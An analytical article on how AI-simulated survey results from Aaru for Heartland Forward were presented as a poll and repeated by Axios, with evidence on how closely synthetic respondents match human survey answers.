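|---|---|
| Which task AI performed | "Simulation-based polling", with no mention of AI |
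| A plain description of what the AI did | Aaru simulated thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioral data |
| Whether humans checked the output, and how | No details, only a claim that Aaru's data are "exceptionally accurate" |
| Number of human respondents | Not given |
| Clear identification of synthetic data | In the method notes only; elsewhere the documents refer to "respondents" and "Americans" |

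The most harmful omission was the number of human respondents. Readers can misunderstand "simulation-based polling methodology", but "Human respondents: 0" would have been hard to misread. Heartland Forward did give a rough number of *simulated* individuals, "thousands", which sounds like a large sample. Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting such counts because they depend on technical details and reveal little about bias or data quality.

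Their own example statement for a simulated study is weaker than their list. It opens with "500 synthetic responses", the sort of count they advise leaving out, and omits that the number of human respondents was zero. It does explain that nobody can calculate a margin of error from synthetic responses, but a reader who doesn't know what "synthetic" means here could finish it without realising that nobody was asked. Other people writing labels will leave this out too if specialists can do so in an example.

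Aaru was the only party that could have supplied most of the missing information, including how its agents produced answers, who had checked them and what tests supported the claim of accuracy. It also knew the work well enough to object when its client called the results a poll. AAPOR's code requires researchers to correct clients' factual misrepresentations of their data in a forum as close as possible to the original. By that standard, Aaru should have asked Heartland Forward to change the word "respondents" and asked Axios to change its story. Aaru may have done so privately.

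Heartland Forward, the client, was responsible for the presentation. It didn't need technical knowledge to write "simulated" in the title of its results sheet. It also had the best opportunity to tell Mike Allen what kind of findings he was quoting, since Walton, who founded its maternal health centre, was on the phone with him.

Axios did the most to spread the figures, though it had the least to do with producing them. It could have asked what Aaru was before citing its findings, and the answer was in the release. Readers would not expect Axios to judge Aaru's accuracy as well, which it could not have done in a morning.

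### A disclosed mixture and an invented poll

A poll can fully disclose its use of AI agents and still report a misleading number. The Public Sentiment Institute disclosed that its March poll combined 373 people with 114 AI agents. AAPOR's later wording takes "poll" to mean that humans are the *primary* source, so the institute could perhaps have kept the name, since 77% of the answers came from people. But if the agents made up 23% of an unweighted total, every ten points of difference between agents and people would shift the topline by 2.3 points.

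A reader could undo this if the institute also published the agents' result separately:

human result = (487 × combined result − 114 × agents' result) / 373

Without a separate result for the human respondents, readers know that a figure is partly artificial but not how much the agents' answers changed it. For example, a figure of 52.3% could combine 60% among the agents with 50% among the people. AAPOR requires pollsters to state the number of human responses and to tell readers that not all participants were human. Requiring the human result as well would help more.

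Median Strategies, which admitted in August that it had faked its polls, poses a different problem. It presented invented numbers as interview results, which AAPOR's code already bans as fabrication. A rule on labelling AI would not have stopped it, because a company willing to invent results can also invent a sample size and dates. Editors can catch this only by asking for details that are harder to fake, such as the name of the panel supplier, and phoning the supplier to check.

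An honest label shows how a simulated poll differs from an invented one, though critics sometimes call simulated polls "fake" too. If Median had admitted from the start that it had made up Francesca Hong's 23-point lead, nobody would have had any use for the number. Aaru's figures, honestly labeled, are still a forecast of what people would say, and a campaign might find that useful even though its accuracy is unknown.

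### The corrected sentence

In the corrected sentence on its website, Axios calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm" but still says that the firm's findings "show" what a majority of people trust.

Axios's correction labelled the company as an AI simulation research firm, but it needed to label the finding as simulated. Journalists often indicate a method by naming a type of company, and "a polling firm" would have told readers that the firm had polled people. But few readers in March 2026 knew what an AI simulation research firm did. It might study simulations, or use AI to analyse interviews. The rest of Axios's sentence suggests that people were interviewed, because findings could hardly "show" what a majority of people trust unless somebody had asked them.

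Axios could have rewritten the sentence to say what Aaru had done:

> Aaru, a company that simulates survey answers with AI, predicts that just over half of Americans would say they trust physicians and nurses on maternal health. It did the work for Heartland Forward and interviewed no one.

Readers of this version learn that the result is a prediction, that no people took part and who paid for it. "Just over half" gives a better idea of the result than "a majority", which could mean 90%. The words "on maternal health" are based on the results sheet, which lists physicians and nurses as "messengers", though Axios would have needed the original question to be sure the wording was accurate. But many readers would wonder why the story included a prediction about trust.

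Axios could also have dropped the claim and kept Walton's reasoning:

> Walton thinks a national campaign "would be less well received", so hers will work through the states and what she calls "trusted stakeholders".

Here the reader gets one named person's judgement and no statement about the public. The interview loses very little, but the reader does not learn that the campaign had commissioned a simulation, which was arguably more newsworthy than the finding.

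Before publication, it would have been better to drop the claim, since the interview did not depend on it. Once readers had seen the claim, quietly removing it would have left them believing it, so the better correction was the rewritten sentence with a note that nobody had been interviewed. The note Axios published is accurate, but it records only that the story now describes Aaru differently, which a reader could take for a minor detail about a company. The same correction belonged in the web copy of the newsletter, which Axios left unchanged.

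### Figures that lose their labels

Critics of the middle view reply that even a good label will not last. The label is usually in a different sentence or document from the figure, and people repeat the figure because it is interesting but leave out the method. If each writer who passes on a figure has an 80% chance of keeping its label, the label will still be there after four retellings only 41% of the time.

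This happened quickly with the maternal health results, and in only one step. Twelve days after the think tank released the 88% figure, Axios' Arkansas story presented it as a fact about Americans.

Reporters often leave margins of error and dates out of stories about ordinary polls too. A reader who sees only "77% of voters said maternal health needs to improve" is missing useful information, but the sentence is still roughly true because voters did say it. If a story leaves out the label on a simulated figure, the same sentence describes answers that nobody gave.

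Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that if political leaders consult AI to learn what the public thinks and then "reflect that back to the public", they create a reality with something artificial at its core. For example, a governor who heard that 88% of Americans were concerned might repeat the figure in a speech, and people who heard the speech might later be polled.

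AAPOR's ban on calling simulations polls would help, because reporters are less likely to drop the word "simulation" from a claim than to leave out a footnote. Even a headline that says "A Heartland Forward simulation found" tells readers the result was simulated. But Allen wrote "findings" in his interview, a word the ban would not have covered. A stronger safeguard is to build the label into the claim, as in "Aaru's model predicts that 88% would call maternal mortality a serious problem", so that a reporter who copied only that clause would still be accurate.

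Reporters paraphrase, however, and may shorten a labeled result to "88% of Americans." The surest way to prevent this mistake is to publish no simulated national percentages, as the critics want. Gallup has adopted much the same rule for its own population estimates, although it expects simulation to be useful and promises to label any simulation it uses.

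## How close simulated answers come to human answers

On the most familiar political questions, a good simulation now comes about as close to public opinion as a poll of 1,000 people, but on many other questions it misses by ten points or more. Researchers found this in a series of tests, most of them in 2026. None of the tests examined Aaru's system, which may be more or less accurate than the similar methods they covered.

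Several of the testers also have an interest in the result. Verasight, which ran the most detailed tests, sells surveys of people, and Morris, their lead author, wrote FiftyPlusOne's policy of excluding simulated polls. But Verasight published the questions and the instructions it gave the model, so readers can check the tests for flaws.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe Verasight's attempt to build the strongest simulated poll it could. They drew 1,000 agents from anonymous census records and added facts about each agent's local area. They used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news source. Finally, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reason through each profile and give a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.

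They scored the results by mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and human percentages across a question's answer options. If people split 40% yes, 50% no and 10% don't know, and the simulation gives 44%, 48% and 8%, the gaps are 4, 2 and 2 points and the error is 2.7 points. Because this is an average, the gap on the answer that matters can be larger.

| Question | Mean absolute error |
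|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress they would vote for | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Taxes, social spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| How much they had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |
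| **Average of all 16 questions** | **6.6** |

The first two results are impressive, since chance alone would make a fresh poll of 1,000 people miss by nearly as much. But party, ideology and past vote almost determine those answers, and pollsters already publish such answers constantly. The simulation did worse on questions where partisanship predicts answers less well or where answers depend on recent events. It also wasn't especially cheap, because repeating the interviews behind it would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

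The test may slightly understate the model's accuracy. Morris and colleagues told the model in their instructions that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for less engaged people on some subjects, naming DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation. Those subjects account for four of the five worst results. If real respondents said "don't know" less often than the researchers expected, part of the error came from the instructions.

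An earlier Verasight test is closer to Heartland Forward's subject. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared the answers of 2,000 adults with simulated answers from personas matching the same people. The average error across 52 questions was 14.5 points. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4. The error was 30 points on a question about people's own experience of inadequate medical care.

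That last result casts further doubt on the simulated figure of nearly 60% for experience of complications in pregnancy or childbirth. There is similar reason to doubt the 43.6% awareness figure, since the worst result in the later test was also for a question about what people knew. This comparison is weaker, because that question was about a strike in Venezuela that took place after the model's training, while maternal mortality is an old subject.

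Morris and Leff also tested questions that let people tick several answers, but left them out of the averages because the model did so badly on them. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people picked. Aaru's agents may have ticked the messengers they trusted from a list. If so, the 52.6% for physicians came from the kind of question that Morris and Leff advise against simulating at all.

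### Fourteen Senate races

A model may do well on an old question because the answer was in its training data. The cleanest check is an out-of-sample test, in which researchers predict outcomes that do not yet exist. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports one. Five weeks before the November midterms, Morris, Leff and Enns used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states and froze the forecasts. They later compared the forecasts with preliminary results and with polling averages from the day of the freeze.

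| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. It applies to the gap between two candidates, so an error of 8.3 points is roughly four points on each candidate's share.

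The polls won, though not by much, and they had a bad year too. One can also separate the lean that all the races shared from the misses particular to each race:

race-by-race error = √( typical error² − average lean² )

That gives about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so about half of the polls' advantage came from leaning less towards the Republicans. Fourteen races on one day are too few to tell whether that would happen again. The test is still more informative than Aaru's near-even forecast in 2024.

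The simulation also relied on human answers and votes. Verasight adjusted its personas to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party membership. No equivalent record exists for trust in nurses. Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for the method.

### How much the set-up matters

Two competent researchers can simulate the same survey and get different results. In his first experiment, Morris found average errors ranging from 4 to 23 points depending on the language model. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in wording altered ChatGPT's answers, and that the same instructions gave significantly different results over three months. Cummins compared 252 ways of building a simulated sample from a few defensible choices. Versions that reproduced one feature of the human data well, such as the spread of answers, often reproduced another poorly, such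 as how answers were related. A company that tunes its system on one kind of task therefore can't assume that it has improved on others.

Using personas may make simulated answers less accurate. Researchers at Prolific, an online platform that sells access to survey respondents, asked 996 Americans about politics and consumer habits, then tried to reproduce the results with a model. In the simplest method, they asked the model to estimate how the whole population would answer. Simulating the 996 people one at a time from demographic personas roughly tripled the error, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Using interview transcripts reduced the error, but not below that of the single estimate.

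Part of the reason is how the researchers collected the answers. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of people who fit a persona would say yes. If it has to give a single answer, it may give yes nearly every time, making the simulated group almost unanimous. When Prolific's researchers asked for a probability for each answer instead, the error fell by 35–48%. Verasight made the same change between its January and June tests, and its error on political questions fell from 12.1 to 6.6 points, although the questions and models also differed.

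No method in the Prolific test came as close to the original sample's answers as a second sample of people did. The second sample is a sensible standard because two human samples never agree perfectly.

Some improvements that simulation companies advertise did not help Verasight. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude left the error about the same. Adding current news made most answers worse, because the news summary acted as a cue and shifted all the agents' answers towards it. Aaru also gives its agents news, but selects stories that each simulated person might see, which may avoid this problem. Asking the model to reason step by step did reduce Verasight's error, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

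### Differences between groups

In Heartland Forward's results, a majority of every audience trusted physicians and nurses, and the shares of Black and white respondents who were extremely concerned about maternal mortality differed by 22 points. Researchers disagree about whether simulations exaggerate or understate such differences between groups.

Pew Research Center tested digital twins against its own survey panel. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

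Verasight found the opposite in its June test, where simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the error for the country as a whole, where mistakes in opposite directions partly cancelled. In the Senate test, the simulation usually got the direction of a difference right but made it too small.

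The way the models answered might explain some of the conflict. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a model that estimates these figures correctly but always gives the more likely answer will show 100% and 0%, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point one. A model that reports probabilities too close to 50% might show 55% and 45%, halving the gap. Verasight's June agents gave probabilities. In its first experiment, the agents had to pick an answer, and the simulation overstated the share of people on both sides of a question about housing rules and put the wrong side ahead.

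Accuracy also depends on the subject. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Pew and Verasight could therefore both be right about their own questions.

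Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's overall average. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports a similar result from a comparison with a national survey in South Korea: the uncorrected simulation added no value for individual segments. These baselines are very simple, but they use human answers that a client like Heartland Forward wouldn't have, so a simulation could still be better than having no data.

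People within a group also differ from each other in more ways than their simulated counterparts do. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from one participant in the European Social Survey. Human answers to 15 attitude questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while simulated answers varied along about five. The model seemed to apply a simple rule to a few cues in each description.

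If Aaru's system shrinks differences between groups, that alone could put every audience just above 50% when the national figure is 52.6%. If it exaggerates them, the 22-point gap between Black and white respondents is too large. Nobody outside the company has the evidence to tell whether it does either. Black women in the United States die from pregnancy and childbirth at a much higher rate than white women, so a real gap in concern would not be surprising, but measuring it would take a survey of people.

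### Where simulations do well

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from predicting the results of experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, whose work *Nature* published in 2026, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In each, the original researchers had shown different groups different messages or situations and compared their answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants. In the 2024 version of their paper, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85. For experiments that GPT-4 could not have read about because they were unpublished when it was trained, the correlation was 0.90. Eva Vivalt's work on randomised trials, which Recht cited, also supports simulation.

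These results are compatible with Verasight's, because an effect is the difference between two percentages. If *A* and *B* are the true shares of people who agree after reading two messages, and *a* and *b* are the model's errors on each, then

predicted effect = (A + a) − (B + b) = (A − B) + (a − b)

When a model's errors for two groups are equal, they cancel out in the difference between the groups. Suppose 50% of people would support longer Medicaid coverage after hearing about it from a governor, and 56% after hearing about it from a nurse. A model that predicts 62% and 68% is 12 points too high both times but gets the 6-point effect exactly right. A poll reports a single percentage, so the full 12-point error would remain.

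Correlation is an even looser test because it doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicted every effect at twice its real size, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.0, and in the 2024 version GPT-4 did tend to predict effects that were too large. That may not matter for choosing the best of several messages. A campaign deciding whether a nurse or a governor should front an advertisement has a decent reason to try a simulation first, and this was one of Heartland Forward's purposes. But a high correlation doesn't show that a figure such as 52.6% of Americans trusting physicians is accurate.

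Market research also offers favourable evidence. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a comparison across 57 consumer surveys in which GPT-4o reached 90.2% "correlation attainment", meaning that its correlation with human results was 90.2% of the correlation that repeated human surveys would have with each other. That is a good score, but like EY's correlation for Aaru, it measures relative standing and can be high even when the simulated answers are consistently too high or too low. In another study, on laptops, an older model's estimates of what people would pay for extra storage and memory were 64–90% of the human figures.

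StatSocial, which sells digital twins, reports in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* an average error of 3.3 points for its "core" surveys, on subjects such as shopping, sport, health and finance. It gives five to six points for typical opt-in panels of people. But StatSocial chose which surveys to count as core, and only 48% of all the surveys it checked had errors below five points. The questions are also mostly about what people do, and a company can draw on records of behaviour to answer those.

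The comparison with opt-in panels is fair in principle, because some cheap polls of people are poor. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) writes that bogus respondents, including AI bots, distort opt-in estimates, particularly for Hispanic adults and young people. A simulation with an error of six points might be at least as accurate as the worst polls of people.

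A high accuracy score for digital twins can mislead. The Stanford researchers reported that their interview-based twins matched people's answers on a long-running American survey 85% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Yet *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.20 between twins and the people they imitate, across 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The twins, tasks and measures all differed. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without showing which people answer no.

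### Whether 52.6% is a majority

The word "majority" in the Axios story was based on simulated figures of 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. Even a poll of people would need a fairly large sample to establish a majority with figures so close to half.

A pollster can distinguish a result from 50% when its distance from 50% is greater than the margin of error. Rearranging the margin-of-error formula gives the number of people required:

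n > 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For physicians, p is 0.526:

n > 3.84 × 0.2493 / 0.026² ≈ 1,420

For nurses, p is 0.521:

n > 3.84 × 0.2496 / 0.021² ≈ 2,175

These numbers assume a simple random sample. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in AP-NORC's July poll, a pollster would need nearly 2,400 interviews for the physicians and 3,600 for the nurses.

Aaru simulated "thousands" of individuals, so it might seem to have passed the test, but all the agents share the model's own error. If *b* is that error, the typical error of the result is roughly

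√( b² + p(1 − p) / n )

When *b* is 6.7 points and *p* is near one half, the typical error is 7.1 points with 500 agents and 6.7 with either 5,000 or 50,000. Morris and colleagues found nearly the same result when they raised the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, which lowered their average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

The published errors give a rough idea of how confident readers can be in the word "majority". The last two columns of the table below give the chance that the true share is above half. These chances assume that errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low, and that nothing else is known about the answer.

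| If the typical miss were as large as in | Average error | Physicians (52.6%) | Nurses (52.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight's question on Trump approval | 2.1 points | 84% | 79% |
| Verasight's 16 questions in June | 6.6 | 62% | 60% |
| Aaru's comparison with EY's survey | 7.1 | 61% | 59% |
| Verasight's question on Venezuela | 12.8 | 56% | 55% |
| Verasight's health care questions in January | 23.4 | 54% | 53% |

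The third row is the only one based on Aaru's own system, though it comes from a survey of wealthy investors. With errors of that size, the simulated poll makes it only somewhat more likely than not that most Americans trust physicians. Even if the poll were as accurate as the simulated answers to the Trump question, which is about the best accuracy anyone has shown, there would be a one-in-six chance that fewer than half do.

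An error in the simulation would matter less for Heartland Forward's other figures. With 88% of simulated respondents calling maternal mortality a serious problem, an error of 6.6 points would give a range of about 81–95%. Support for longer Medicaid coverage, at 75.7%, would still be above half if it were 23 points too high. The finding Axios chose from Heartland Forward's published national results could barely support the word Axios used.

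### What people say about doctors and nurses

Pollsters have often asked people about doctors and nurses, but not with Aaru's question. Gallup asks Americans every year to rate the honesty and ethics of various professions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, asks them whom they trust for health recommendations. Roy Perlis and colleagues asked about trust in physicians and hospitals in a series of large online surveys, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024.

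| Source | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aaru, March 2026 (simulated) | Trust in physicians as "messengers" | 52.6% |
| Aaru, March 2026 (simulated) | Trust in nurses as "messengers" | 52.1% |
| Gallup, December 2024 | Medical doctors have high or very high honesty and ethics | 53% |
| Gallup, December 2024 | Nurses have high or very high honesty and ethics | 76% |
| KFF, January 2025 | Trust their own doctor at least a fair amount on health | 85% |
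| Perlis and colleagues, January 2024 | "A lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals | 40% |

Polls of people have found trust in doctors ranging from 40% to 85%, mostly because they asked different questions. Many people who say they trust physicians "some" would not say "a lot", and people tend to think better of their own doctor than of the profession.

Aaru's figure for physicians is almost the same as Gallup's, but its figure for nurses is 24 points lower. Gallup's respondents rate nurses as far more honest than doctors, while Aaru's simulation shows no difference between them. Both results could be right if Americans consider nurses more honest but would listen to either about maternal health. A survey asking people Aaru's own question would settle this.

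Axios published a claim about people's *own* doctors and nurses. For doctors, KFF's result suggests that the claim is true by a wide margin. But if Aaru's 52.6% was an estimate of how many people trust their own doctor, it was probably about 30 points too low.

A method can reach a correct conclusion without measuring anything. Most people would have guessed that a majority trust their own doctors, and a program that answered "a majority" to every question about trust would have got this one right. In the Prolific researchers' test, the method that was worst at reproducing how people's answers divided was among the best at naming the most popular answer. To find out whether Aaru's system measures trust, someone would have to compare its percentages with people's answers on many questions, including some where the obvious guess is wrong.
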